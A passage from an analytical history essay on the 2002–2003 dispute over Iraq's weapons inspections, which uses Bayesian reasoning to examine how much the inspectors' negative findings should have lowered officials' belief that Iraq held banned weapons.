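He said the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Saddam Hussein was doing, and he saw no reason to believe it now. An agency's past errors are a fair guide to how far to trust it, and the IAEA had raised no alarm before 1991 while Iraq built an enormous uranium programme.

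But by Cheney's own account, American intelligence had made the same mistake. He said that before the 1991 war, when he was defence secretary, he was told Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, and that he learned afterwards it had been one or two years away. In the Nashville speech, he gave the figures as five to ten years and perhaps one, and attributed the wrong estimate to America's top intelligence analysts. If the failure of 1991 disqualified the IAEA in 2003, it also disqualified the CIA, whose disagreement with ElBaradei he had just cited.

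The IAEA had gained much wider search powers since 1991, while American intelligence agencies had lost most of their sources in Iraq when the inspectors left in 1998.

Nine days before the interview, ElBaradei had told the Security Council that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents were not authentic. Cheney could have disputed either finding on its merits, but his answer mentioned neither. He objected to the IAEA as a source, and that objection would have applied to any report clearing Iraq, however thorough. He also said that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". He presumably meant a weapons programme, since the White House had said in January that it had never claimed Iraq possessed nuclear weapons.

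The inspectors' work changed what British officials, unlike American ones, were prepared to say about the nuclear evidence, at least in private. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, told the other Security Council members after their meeting of 7 March that there was "no real evidence of non-compliance on the nuclear weapons file". He added that Britain was sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

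### Whose job it was to find the weapons

The argument with the strongest legal basis was that inspectors had no duty to find anything. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made it most clearly on the day of the inspectors' first full report. He said the issue was not how much longer inspectors needed "to search in the dark" but how much longer Iraq should have "to turn on the light" (Powell 2003, *Briefing on the Iraq Weapons Inspectors' 60-Day Report*). President Bush made the same point in his State of the Union address the next day, saying that nobody had sent the inspectors on a scavenger hunt across a country the size of California.

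Powell argued that inspectors could examine only the places they knew about and would learn nothing about the rest without the host country's active help, so more months of the same work would settle little. He cited Kazakhstan and Ukraine, among others, as countries that had given such help, and Ari Fleischer, the president's spokesman, added South Africa. Resolution 1441 did place the burden on Iraq, and Blix had said that morning that Iraq did not yet seem to have genuinely accepted the demand to disarm.

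This argument also dealt most directly with what was happening on the ground. Powell complained that inspectors had not interviewed any Iraqi in private, could not use aerial surveillance and lacked a full list of the people who had worked on the weapons. All three complaints were true, or nearly so, in January, but by 7 March Iraq had begun to give way on each. Blix considered this progress late and incomplete, and the threat of invasion had plainly produced much of it.

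The American position did not soften in March, though it should have, at least a little, if the complaints had been the real obstacle. When the Meet the Press interviewer asked Cheney what Saddam Hussein could do to stop the war, Cheney said he was "hard-put to specify" anything that would now be credible.

Powell also claimed that the inspectors had evidence of Iraq moving or hiding items at sites just before they arrived, but the inspectors had seen no convincing sign that the Iraqis knew they were coming.

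The argument failed whenever a speaker moved from Iraq's obligations to claims about what it possessed. Powell said that if Iraq were committed to disarmament, it would drive its mobile biological laboratories to UNMOVIC's headquarters and park them outside. If Iraq had no such laboratories, it could not pass this test, however honest it was. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed Aldouri, answered on 14 February with the proverb "an empty hand has nothing to give". His answer carried little weight because a government hiding weapons would have said the same.

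Fleischer turned the same confusion into arithmetic on 27 January. He told reporters that the UN said Iraq possessed 30,000 chemical warheads and munitions and that inspectors had found 16 in eight weeks. At that pace, he said, they would need almost 300 years to find the rest, as the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003) records. The sum is correct:

**30,000 ÷ 16 × 8 weeks = 15,000 weeks, or about 288 years**

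But the 30,000 were munitions that Iraq had not accounted for, and nobody knew how many still existed. Fleischer took the low rate of discovery as a measure of how much remained to be found, but the rate could just as well have been low because few munitions were left. Iraq itself had reported four of the 16 warheads.

Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, stated the presumption openly in the Council's private session of 14 February. He said there was overwhelming evidence that Iraq had once had the weapons, and that without evidence that Iraq had destroyed them "we had to work on the basis that it existed". This is a defensible rule for negotiating with Iraq, but it does not show how likely it was that Iraq still had the weapons.

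British officials gave Iraq's denials equally little credit. On 2 October 2002 Iraq published a detailed rebuttal of the British government's September dossier on its weapons. Iraq denied having chemical or biological weapons and made specific claims about named factories. The JIC's staff called the rebuttal "very weak; long on rhetoric and short on detail". Government press officers headed their response "Iraq: Still Playing Games" and did not address the denials. The Iraq Inquiry found that nobody considered how much Iraq would have risked by publishing specific denials that inspectors might soon prove false. Iraq had been caught lying before, so the rebuttal was not strong evidence, but it was stronger evidence than a general denial would have been.

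### What the intelligence agencies knew

Officials also told the Council that they had evidence the inspectors lacked. In one speech in October 2002, Greenstock said three times that "reliable intelligence" supported Britain's analysis. On 5 February 2003, Powell spent more than an hour showing the Council satellite photographs and describing defectors' accounts and intercepted conversations. He assured the Council that every statement he made was based on solid sources.

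The appeal to secret intelligence is, in principle, the most defensible reply. A spy may hear private conversations among officials that inspectors would not learn about by visiting buildings, so a government with a good source inside the regime would be right to keep believing in weapons that nobody had found. Rumsfeld said in January that the government could not simply publish such evidence because doing so might endanger the troops then assembling in the Gulf.

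Much of Powell's evidence was weak for reasons the Council could not see. It included Curveball's story and claims from the INC source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. Blix could challenge only what Powell showed in public. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he met Tony Blair, the British prime minister, the day after the speech and raised several questions about it. On 14 February he told the Council that the lorries Powell had presented as part of a clean-up before inspections might have been moving ordinary munitions.

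On 7 March, Greenstock told the Council in private that the United States and Britain had spent time and money finding out the truth, and so knew that Iraq was moving its weapons every 12 hours. British defence intelligence had written on 12 February that Iraq kept such material in one place for at most 24 hours. If these claims were right, a tip could be true even when the inspector who followed it found an empty building, so almost no visit could count against the intelligence.

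The governments had given the inspectors tips, which provided some measure of how good the intelligence was. Britain passed on about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service who led a British review of the intelligence in 2004, heard that UNMOVIC had visited seven of these sites, examined part of another and surveyed one more with radar. But defence intelligence wrote in February 2003 that the inspectors had been to all but one of the sites Britain recommended, so the two counts may not cover the same list.

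MI6 reckoned that British intelligence had led to two of UNMOVIC's three finds. These two appear to have been the illegally imported missile engines and the box of nuclear papers in a scientist's home. The engines were a real violation, but the IAEA learned nothing new from the papers.

Blair and Straw later confirmed that Britain had handed over all its own intelligence relevant to the inspections. If so, it had no better list of locations in reserve. It still had reporting on Iraq's policy and intentions, which inspectors could not check, and some of that was proving unreliable too. By 18 February 2003 MI6 had found that a source had been lying to it. His reporting had reached ministers in September 2002 as evidence that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. MI6 did not tell Downing Street, and it did not formally withdraw the reports until July 2003.

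### Blix's call with Blair

Blair telephoned Blix on 20 February, two days after that entry in MI6's records. They talked for 45 minutes, mainly about an ultimatum to Iraq and how to test whether Iraq was meeting it. The Iraq Inquiry's documents include the British note of the call and the account Blix later gave in his book.

Blix told Blair that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding some weapons of mass destruction, but that the intelligence he had received was "not all that compelling" and he needed evidence to put before the Council. By his own account, he added that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites they had visited on the basis of intelligence. He said there was perhaps not much in Iraq, and that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" if 250,000 men invaded and found very little.

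When Blix questioned how good the intelligence was, Blair restated its conclusion, replying that "our intelligence was clear that Saddam had reconstituted his WMD programme". Blair may well have believed that he had more intelligence than Blix did, and MI6 had given him no reason to think that any of it had been discredited.

Blix complained of "a flow of half promises" from Baghdad and accepted that Iraq should face deadlines and benchmarks, but he asked for more time. He had begun with much the same belief as Blair, having read the same history of Iraqi lies, and had more contact with Iraqi officials than any Western leader. After three months of searching, he still thought the weapons were probably there, but he was less sure of it and had much less confidence in the people who said so. None of the American or British officials quoted here admitted to a similar change of mind before the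 war.

In public that month, Blix told the Council only that the weapons might or might not exist. If he had also said that he was beginning to doubt there was much to find, the governments that wanted more time would have had a stronger case. But they would also have heard that he still thought Iraq was hiding something.

### The cost of waiting

Some American replies did not depend on how likely it was that Iraq had the weapons. Bush said in a speech on 7 October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, "the smoking gun", that could come as a mushroom cloud. Fleischer told reporters in January 2003 that by the time anyone saw smoke coming out of the gun, it would be too late. Cheney argued on 16 March that war would cost less now than in one to three years, when Iraq might have nuclear weapons.

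The logic is sound within limits. If a government thinks an attack would be a hundred times worse than a war to prevent it, it should fight even when the chance of an attack is just over 1 per cent. No inspection could have reduced the probability of hidden weapons to that level by March 2003, so by this reasoning the inspectors' reports hardly mattered.

Cheney compared the consequences of a war in 2003 with those of a war against a better-armed Iraq later. He left out the possibility that continued monitoring would keep Iraq from becoming better armed, which was a large part of its purpose. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the British cabinet on 17 March and asked why war was necessary that week, while the presence of inspectors was blocking Saddam Hussein's ambitions.

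The administration was inconsistent about what would satisfy it. In October Bush had said that if Saddam Hussein met all of the UN's conditions, this would itself show that the regime had changed. On 15 January Rumsfeld said that even if Saddam Hussein left, his successor would have to meet the same demands. Cheney went furthest on 16 March, saying that if Saddam Hussein gave up everything the next day, "even if it was complete and total", the United States would have to assume that he would soon start again. The only acceptable outcome Cheney could think of was for Saddam Hussein to disarm and leave the country.

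Once Cheney had taken that position, the inspectors could not answer his objection. They could report on weapons, factories and documents, but he was now objecting to what Saddam Hussein might do in the future.

### France, Germany and Russia

On 27 January, the day of the inspectors' first full report, the French, German and Russian governments said the inspectors should have more time. Powell responded that some countries were satisfied with passive cooperation, which was not what resolution 1441 demanded.

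In a joint memorandum of 24 February 2003, France, Germany and Russia wrote that suspicions remained but that nobody had produced evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. They did not claim that Iraq had disarmed, and they wanted stronger inspections with a timetable. Blix told Blair that the French and Germans were "unsure" about the mobile biological factories. The German intelligence service had Curveball, the main source for the claim that those factories existed.

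On 16 March President Jacques Chirac suggested he might accept a deadline of 30 or 60 days. In an interview, Cheney called the idea a non-starter and listed the times since 1995 when France had resisted pressure on Iraq. He included the creation of UNMOVIC, which he said France had opposed, although it had abstained. He had given the same kind of answer about the IAEA. It was fair to suspect French motives, but they had no bearing on whether the Council would learn anything from another 60 days.

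The governments disagreed less about whether Iraq might have weapons than about whether the inspectors were learning enough to be worth waiting for. Even Cook, the best-known opponent of the war in the British cabinet, expected the troops to find something. After questioning Scarlett at an intelligence briefing on 20 February, he thought that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense, meaning weapons it could deliver against a city, but that it probably did have biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions.

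### The estimates were never reopened

Neither the American nor the British intelligence agencies formally revised their judgement that Iraq had banned weapons between the start of inspections and the invasion. In January 2003 the American agencies repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent from their October 2002 estimate. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that they had not used their own formal procedures for challenging assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) found that assessments and official warnings about Iraq's weapons rose steeply in 2002 and peaked at the start of the war, after inspectors had spent nearly four months in Iraq without finding stockpiles.

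The British record is more detailed. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) made its main judgement on 9 September 2002, before the inspectors returned. On 18 December it assessed Iraq's weapons declaration, partly by comparing it with the government's own September dossier, so a declaration that left out weapons described in the dossier was bound to look false. Butler's review noted that the JIC did not assess the declaration again, although the question of further material breach depended on it.

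Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) continued to assess Iraq, and on 19 March 2003 it recognised that Iraq would probably have only a limited ability to use chemical or biological weapons. But nobody asked the JIC to reconsider whether Iraq had them, and it did not offer to. When its chairman, John Scarlett, and Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, met on 3 January to decide which existing judgements needed testing again, they did not include those on Iraq's weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor the policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq might have none.

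The inquiry thought the JIC should have formally reassessed its judgements after Blix's report of 14 February or, at the latest, after his report of 7 March. Butler's review had already said it was "surprised" that nobody had re-evaluated the quality of the intelligence.

Scarlett later said that until early March he believed UNMOVIC's discoveries were bearing the intelligence out. His belief had some basis, because the JIC had predicted that inspectors would do better at missile sites than with chemical or biological weapons, and their biggest find was a missile, the Al Samoud 2. He thought that his view would have changed if the inspections had gone on. Julian Miller, who ran the JIC's assessments staff, said that when a tip led nowhere they could not tell whether the intelligence was bad or the inspectors had been too slow. One empty building could not settle that question. A reassessment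 would have had to compare the number of empty buildings with the number expected if the intelligence was good.

The nearest thing to a review came on 17 March, the day the UN announced the inspectors' withdrawal, when Manning asked Scarlett how strong the evidence was that Saddam Hussein had the weapons. Scarlett replied in a minute that began with Iraq's past programmes. He warned that past possession was not enough and might have started rumours that came back to Britain as fact. He wrote that satellite images could not prove that Iraq had a chemical or biological programme, and that the JIC had not used them as proof. Intercepted communications had mainly provided useful information about purchases for missiles and drones. The remaining evidence came from human sources, whose reports he called "clear and consistent". He did not mention the source whom MI6 had caught lying, and probably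 did not know about the lie.

Scarlett called UNMOVIC's failure to find significant weapons "disappointing" but "not wholly unexpected", since the JIC had warned in October that Iraq might outwit the inspectors. He wrote that Iraq's holdings were hard to quantify and undoubtedly much smaller than in 1991. He still concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them and make more.

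Manning passed the minute to Blair, saying he wanted him to have it "before action begins". Blair wrote back, "Good." The Iraq Inquiry found that the JIC had never formally considered the advice and that no minister other than Blair had received it.

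## How much the negative findings should have changed belief by March 2003

Officials reassessing Iraq's weapons in March 2003 would have had to decide how much weight to give nearly four months of searching. What was learned after the invasion doesn't help answer that question, because officials could have reasoned well from what they knew and still been wrong.

### When absence of evidence counts

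On 6 June 2002 Donald Rumsfeld told reporters at NATO headquarters in Brussels that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Archaeologists and criminologists use the same saying, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who argue that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses probability theory to show that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when somebody has looked. The main condition is that the evidence must be more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it does not. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that it exists, for anyone who was not already certain.

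Stephens illustrates the exception with a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, probably no bear has visited. But if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, the snow will be clean whether or not a bear has visited, so clean snow is no evidence. Rumsfeld's argument about denial and deception treated the Iraqi government like this friend, so it works only if the government would have hidden every trace of a weapons program from the inspectors.

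Most real cases lie between a perfect cover-up and a perfect search. A LessWrong post, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, describes the saying as a limit that a case can approach, since missing evidence matters less when there was less chance of seeing it if the thing exists. In one of its examples, a person who has waited half an hour for a bus that should come every ten minutes has good reason to suspect that the bus isn't running.

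UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than three years when Rumsfeld made the remark that Stephens treats as a comment on their failure to find weapons. By Stephens's own test, the remark was close to true then, because nobody was searching on the ground. It stopped being true in November 2002, when inspectors returned with some chance of finding weapons.

The most important question in the dispute was how likely inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them. On 13 March 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003), which prepares reports for members of Congress, listed reasons to think their chances were better or worse than before. UNMOVIC and the IAEA worked together better than UNSCOM and the IAEA had, and the threat of war had probably increased the pressure on Iraq to comply. But Iraq had had four years in which to hide weapons work in civilian factories. A later edition,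 Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, concluded that people may have judged Iraq's compliance less by the evidence than by their "assumptions about the effectiveness and utility of inspections".

The number of inspections does not settle how much belief should have changed. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reported in January that inspectors had carried out more than 350 inspections in two months with unfettered access, but a team can visit hundreds of places where there was never anything to find. Outsiders also lack the records needed to estimate how good the searches were. In the preface to his SIPRI study, Kelley complains that only very high-level summaries of the nuclear inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya are readily available, without details of the tools or the day-to-day problems inspectors faced.

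### What one search does to a strong belief

The American and British agencies did not put a number on their belief either, so all the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose that "high confidence" meant a prior of 95 per cent that Iraq had banned weapons, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that the inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding the weapons if they existed. The calculation is the one for the lost passport:

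**19 × (1 − 0.7) = 5.7, or about 85 per cent**

For someone who was 95 per cent sure that Iraq had banned weapons, the odds were 19 to 1. If inspectors had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting such weapons, finding none would lower the odds to 15.2 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. Reaching even odds would require a detection probability of about 95 per cent, which few searches of a whole country achieve.

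An official who began 95 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons could therefore have read every report from Blix and ElBaradei, reasoned correctly, and still thought in March that it probably did. Blix himself thought so in February. But the official's estimate of the chance that Iraq had none would have risen from one in twenty to about one in seven, which is a large change for a government about to go to war over the weapons.

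Someone who began 70 per cent sure that Iraq had banned weapons would have ended at about 41 per cent after the same search. If the search had a 70 per cent chance of detecting weapons that existed, finding nothing would cut the odds from 2.33 to 0.7. Two governments that started with different beliefs could therefore have agreed on the quality of the search and still disagreed on whether Iraq probably had weapons.

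Repeated searches can move even a strong prior if they are independent. Ten searches that find nothing, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting weapons if Iraq has them, multiply the odds that it does by 0.8 ten times, or by about 0.11 in total. A prior of 95 per cent falls to about 67 per cent. But the searches would not be independent if there were a 20 per cent chance that Iraq kept its weapons in buildings, where any search would find them, and an 80 per cent chance that it kept them on lorries, where none would. The first failed search would then lower the probability from 95 to about 94 per cent, and the other nine would not change it.

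UNMOVIC's 731 inspections included both repeated checks of the same kind and checks by different methods. About four-fifths of the sites were known to inspectors before 1998, so a government hiding barrels would have avoided them, and another hundred visits there would have added little. Sampling river water, copying a trading company's files and walking through a factory were more nearly independent checks. Iraq would have had to defeat each in a different way, so a few such methods provided more evidence than many repetitions of one.

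### A uranium plant, a chemical factory and a garage

The detection probability also depended on what the inspectors were looking for, and "weapons of mass destruction" covered things of very different sizes.

A revived nuclear programme would have been the easiest of the suspected weapons programmes to find. Iraq would have needed thousands of centrifuges, and a large building, a power supply, uranium and trained staff to run them. By March 2003 the IAEA was collecting airborne particles every week from three samplers, and in three weeks its radiation survey team had entered more than 75 facilities, including army camps, truck parks and residential areas. Iraq had also given it the names and current workplaces of more than 300 people. A secret enrichment plant would have had to avoid detection by all these checks, in a country whose industry had decayed.

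Inspectors might still have missed a few scientists designing a bomb on paper. In a 1997 report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA had already acknowledged a remote possibility that undetected duplicate facilities existed.

Chemical production was harder to find. It needs reaction vessels, tonnes of ingredients and workers, and it may leave residues that inspectors can sample. But an ordinary chemical plant can do some of the work, and Iraq could have made a batch and cleaned the equipment before the inspectors arrived. Negative samples in January 2003 would have been fairly good evidence that a plant was not making nerve agent that month, but weaker evidence that it had made none the previous spring.

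A small stock left over from before 1991 would have been the hardest to find, and it could still have been very dangerous. According to UNMOVIC (2004), one of Iraq's 155-millimetre mustard shells held about 3.5 litres. If each shell takes up a space 16 centimetres square and 70 centimetres long, the 550 missing shells would occupy about ten cubic metres and fit into a garage. The 5,000 litres of anthrax that Blix mentioned would fill 25 ordinary oil drums. A White House document quoted Richard Butler, the former head of UNSCOM, as saying that one missile warhead could hold about 140 litres of VX, enough to kill up to a million people.

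The table applies the formula to each target:

| Target | Detection probability (illustrative) | Posterior from a 95% prior | Posterior from a 70% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revived nuclear programme | 90% | 66% | 19% |
| Chemical production | 60% | 88% | 48% |
| Small hidden stock | 5% | 95% | 69% |

Readers can replace these detection probabilities with their own, but it is hard to find defensible estimates that would change their order.

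The American estimate gave Iraq at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent. A shell holds roughly 4.4 kilograms of mustard, so 100 tonnes would fill about 22,500 shells, some forty times the missing 550. Iraq could have protected most of this stock by dividing it among 45 hiding places with 500 shells in each, but that would have made it harder to keep the whole stock secret. If each hiding place had only a 2 per cent chance of a thorough search, and the chances were independent, inspectors would have had a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁴⁵).

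The negative findings were therefore much stronger evidence against the weapons described in the October estimate than against the claim that Iraq had kept something. In March 2003, someone could reasonably have held on to the weaker claim while largely giving up the stronger one, which the governments were asserting.

### Why a find and a failure to find cannot both count for weapons

Before a search, a person with a prior of 95 per cent should already expect to be either more or less confident afterwards. Take the search with a detection probability of 70 per cent. The chance that it finds weapons is 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5 per cent, and in that case the probability rises to 100 per cent. The chance that it finds nothing is 33.5 per cent, and in that case the probability falls to about 85 per cent. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior:

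**0.665 × 100% + 0.335 × 85% = 95%**

If finding weapons and finding none both raised the probability that Iraq had them, the average would be above 95 per cent, so the prior should have been higher before anyone searched. Someone who knows in advance that any result will make him more confident should already be more confident, and once he is, the possible results can no longer all raise his confidence.

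British officials broke this rule when they treated the discovery of illegal missiles as support for the intelligence and empty buildings as a sign of Iraqi cunning. Each inference can be defended alone, but together they meant that no inspection result could count as evidence against Iraq having the weapons, unless it explained away the existing evidence, as the IAEA's work on the tubes did.

Not everything the inspectors reported pointed in the same direction. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq had left out of its declaration a table recording the import of some 650 kilograms of growth medium, as The Independent reported from his text. The omission looked deliberate, because somebody had renumbered the pages. If such an omission was twice as likely when Iraq had hidden anthrax as when it had not, it would double the odds of hidden anthrax, while a search with a 5 per cent chance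 of finding a few drums would barely lower them. A careful analyst could have thought hidden anthrax somewhat more probable in February 2003 than in November 2002, and a nuclear programme much less probable.

### What can be saved of Rumsfeld's argument

Rumsfeld said in January that finding nothing could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. A failed search does make it more likely that any weapons are well hidden, but it also makes it less likely that there are any. The CIA partly grasped this in its memorandum about the mobile laboratories. Rumsfeld could fairly have said that if Iraq had weapons, it was hiding them well, but he assumed that it had them.

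Earl Warren, later chief justice of the United States, went further in February 1942, when he was attorney general of California. Ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he testified in San Francisco before a congressional committee hearing evidence about people of Japanese descent on the west coast. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), he said some people inferred from the lack of sabotage in the state since the war began that none had been planned. He called that lack "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date, as it had timed Pearl Harbor. When the chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to tip their hands now, Warren agreed.

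Warren was right that, if there was an organised network, ten quiet weeks made it more likely to be disciplined and waiting than careless. But he was wrong to treat the quiet as evidence that a network existed. An essay on the website Read the Sequences uses his testimony to make the general point that an absence of sabotage is less likely with a secret network than without one, so it must make a network less probable. The quiet was only weak evidence against a network. If a waiting network had a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet for ten weeks, a suspicion of 20 per cent should have fallen to about 18.

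He made the same mistake about informants. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyalty, and all of them said no. He found this "almost unbelievable" because Germans and Italians did come forward with information. But people with nothing to report would also have been silent. His officials had hardly searched either, since Washington had told state and local police to leave subversive activity to the FBI.

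Warren supported a presidential order that let the army remove people, including citizens, from military areas. He told the committee that with Japanese Americans there was no way to establish who was loyal, and once he believed that, nothing they did could count in their favour.

Rumsfeld's initial suspicion was better justified than Warren's, because Iraq had hidden whole weapons programmes before, while Warren could not point to one act of sabotage. But inspectors were actively searching Iraq, so their negative findings should have reduced Rumsfeld's suspicion by more than the absence of sabotage should have reduced Warren's.

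### What the findings did to the sources

The calculations so far have held the prior fixed, but a prior of 95 per cent rested on reports that the inspectors were also testing.

Suppose that, without any recent intelligence, Iraq's history of concealment justified a 70 per cent probability that it still had weapons of mass destruction. To raise that to 95 per cent, the reports from defectors, spies and satellites must have multiplied the odds by about eight. If the inspectors' work shows that the reports deserve much less trust and should only have doubled the odds, the probability falls to 82 per cent before accounting for the searches. A search that had a 70 per cent chance of finding the weapons if they existed, but found nothing, then lowers it to 58 per cent. If the reports deserve no weight, the same search lowers it to 41 per cent.

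| What the intelligence reports were worth | Prior | After a search with a 70% detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Odds × 8 | 95% | 85% |
| Odds × 2 | 82% | 58% |
| Nothing | 70% | 41% |

In this example, the loss of trust in the source lowers belief more than the search itself does. It also lowers belief about sites that no inspector has visited, because a source whose tip fails at one site becomes less believable about all the others.

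A tip from a good source can fail because Iraq moved the weapons. Suppose that an official is 80 per cent sure that a source is good, that tips from a good source lead to a find 60 per cent of the time, and that tips from a bad one do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. After five independent failures, the official should be only about 5 per cent sure that the source is good. If Iraq moved weapons so often that even a good source's tips worked only one time in five, the same failures would still cut the official's confidence from 80 to 63 per cent. Movement would prevent any loss of confidence only if it made a good source's tips no more likely to succeed than a bad one's.

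Not every tip failed, and a forged document about uranium is no reason to disbelieve a defector's claims about biological weapons. The Niger papers mattered beyond the uranium claim mainly because American agencies had held copies for months and left it to the IAEA to establish that they were forgeries. That was a reason to ask how well the agencies had checked their other evidence.

The IAEA's work should have lowered belief in a revived nuclear programme both by explaining the aluminium tubes and by finding no sign of such a programme. In December 2000 the intelligence agencies had seen no major steps towards revival, and the tubes later became their strongest new evidence for it. Once the IAEA had explained the tubes, a fair analyst would have gone most of the way back to the judgement of 2000, allowing something for the magnets and other purchases. If the prior probability of a revived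 programme was 40 per cent, a search that had a 90 per cent chance of detecting one and found nothing would have reduced it to about 6 per cent. ElBaradei's statement on 7 March that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of revival fits that figure far better than it fits the agencies' "high confidence" of October 2002.

The public knew about the aluminum tubes and the Niger forgeries, but the warnings about the human sources were in the agencies' own files. The agencies therefore had more reason than anyone else to lower the prior probability that Iraq had banned weapons.

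### Wolf's defence of the estimate

In July 2003 the economist Charles Wolf defended the intelligence in a *Wall Street Journal Europe* article, which the Hoover Institution republished as *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that estimates are statements of probability and that improbable things happen. If the odds were five to one that Iraq had the weapons, its having none would be hardly any reason to fault the estimate. A run of surprises in unrelated estimates, such as one about North Korea, would give more reason to fault the intelligence.

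A weather forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain has not blundered if the day is dry. Likewise, a forecaster who gives five-to-one odds, about 83 per cent, should be wrong one time in six. The chance of being wrong on two unrelated questions in a row is one in 36, and on three it is one in 216, which is why Wolf says that suspicion should rise exponentially with each error.

However, his example assumes less certainty than the agencies expressed, which makes bad luck a more plausible explanation for their error. They had stated with high confidence that Iraq *has* chemical and biological weapons. If that meant 95 per cent certainty, they would be wrong through bad luck one time in twenty, and if it meant 99 per cent, one time in a hundred.

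Wolf could reply that the agencies' errors about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were related, since analysts had let their confidence about one kind of weapon support their confidence about another. The errors should therefore count as closer to one than to three. But in that case the agreement among the three judgements was always weak evidence, and the agencies should have been less confident to begin with.

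The stronger objection is that the estimate Wolf defended was out of date. It was made from "yesterday's evidence", and he cited Powell's presentation to the Council without mentioning the inspections. Even if five to one was a fair estimate in October 2002, it should have fallen by March 2003 unless the inspectors had had no chance of finding anything. If they had a 70 per cent chance of detecting weapons that existed, finding none cuts Wolf's odds from 5:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60 per cent.

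Wolf also argued that a president must choose which mistake is worse: acting on weapons that turn out not to exist, or ignoring weapons that do. The Bush administration feared the second more, and Wolf agreed. For someone who fears hidden weapons enough, this argument could justify the decision even if the probability that Iraq had them was 60 per cent, but it gives no reason to leave that probability at 95. It also assumes that the president had to choose at once, when more months of inspection would have reduced the risk of both mistakes, though they would have required keeping an army waiting in the Gulf.

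### What South Africa could show

If a search that finds nothing barely weakens a strong belief that a state has weapons, a disarmed state needs a better way to be believed. Blix and the White House both pointed to South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons, given them up and persuaded the world that it had.

South Africa was less open at first than this suggests. It dismantled its bombs before it signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1991, and the inventory of nuclear material it then submitted did not mention a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center. There had long been claims that such a programme existed, and the agency's member states asked it to check that the inventory was complete. Inspectors started in November 1991, sixteen months before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs on 24 March 1993.

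The evidence that eventually persuaded people came from those records. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, all current or former IAEA safeguards officials, describes how inspectors examined operating and accounting records from the time and analysed the type and quantity of the nuclear material. The inspectors needed wide cooperation from the authorities to enter closed plants and read the old operating records. After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the agency to every site associated with that programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).

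The search in South Africa also found nothing hidden, but it was much more likely to have detected hidden material if there had been any. Inspectors can use an enrichment plant's records to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, then weigh and analyse what is there. A government that had kept a bomb's worth would have had to falsify years of records to match both the remaining uranium and the plant itself. The records, uranium and plant were therefore much more likely to agree if South Africa was telling the truth.

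De Klerk's confession also made South Africa's disarmament easier to believe, because a government still hiding bombs would have had little reason to announce a programme that it had left out of its own inventory. Iraq had made large admissions too, in 1991 and 1995, but mostly after inspectors had caught it or because a defector was about to talk. Such admissions are much weaker evidence that nothing else remains.

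Iraq could have copied some of this in 2002. It could have pressed its scientists harder to accept private interviews from the first week, named the people who destroyed the weapons in December instead of February, and kept the table of growth medium in its declaration. But it could not have restored the records it said it had burned or measured anthrax it had poured into the ground.

South Africa, which Blix held up as a model, had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, only the end of the nuclear one went through international verification. By March 2003, nuclear weapons were the kind on which Iraq had the least left to explain. No country has had to use South Africa's method to pass the test that Iraq faced on chemical and biological weapons.

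## 2003 to 2005: the Iraq Survey Group's search after the invasion

In June 2003 Hans Blix gave the Security Council his last briefing before he retired. His inspectors had not settled whether Iraq still had banned weapons, but he thought searchers now could, since they could go anywhere in the country and witnesses no longer had to fear the old government. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* quotes him as trusting that "it should be possible to establish the truth we all want to know". The United States saw no immediate role for his inspectors and was already running its own search.

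That search had begun badly. In September 2002 the Pentagon had asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to hunt for the weapons, and they recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. Planners instead created a military unit that followed the invading army and checked suspected sites as troops captured them, but it found no stocks. Duelfer also writes in *Finding the Truth*, his account for the CIA's journal, that military and CIA teams were meanwhile looking for Iraqi weapons officials independently of each other. By early June 2003 American-led teams had visited more than 230 suspected sites in eleven weeks, according to the Associated Press.

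### The group and its methods

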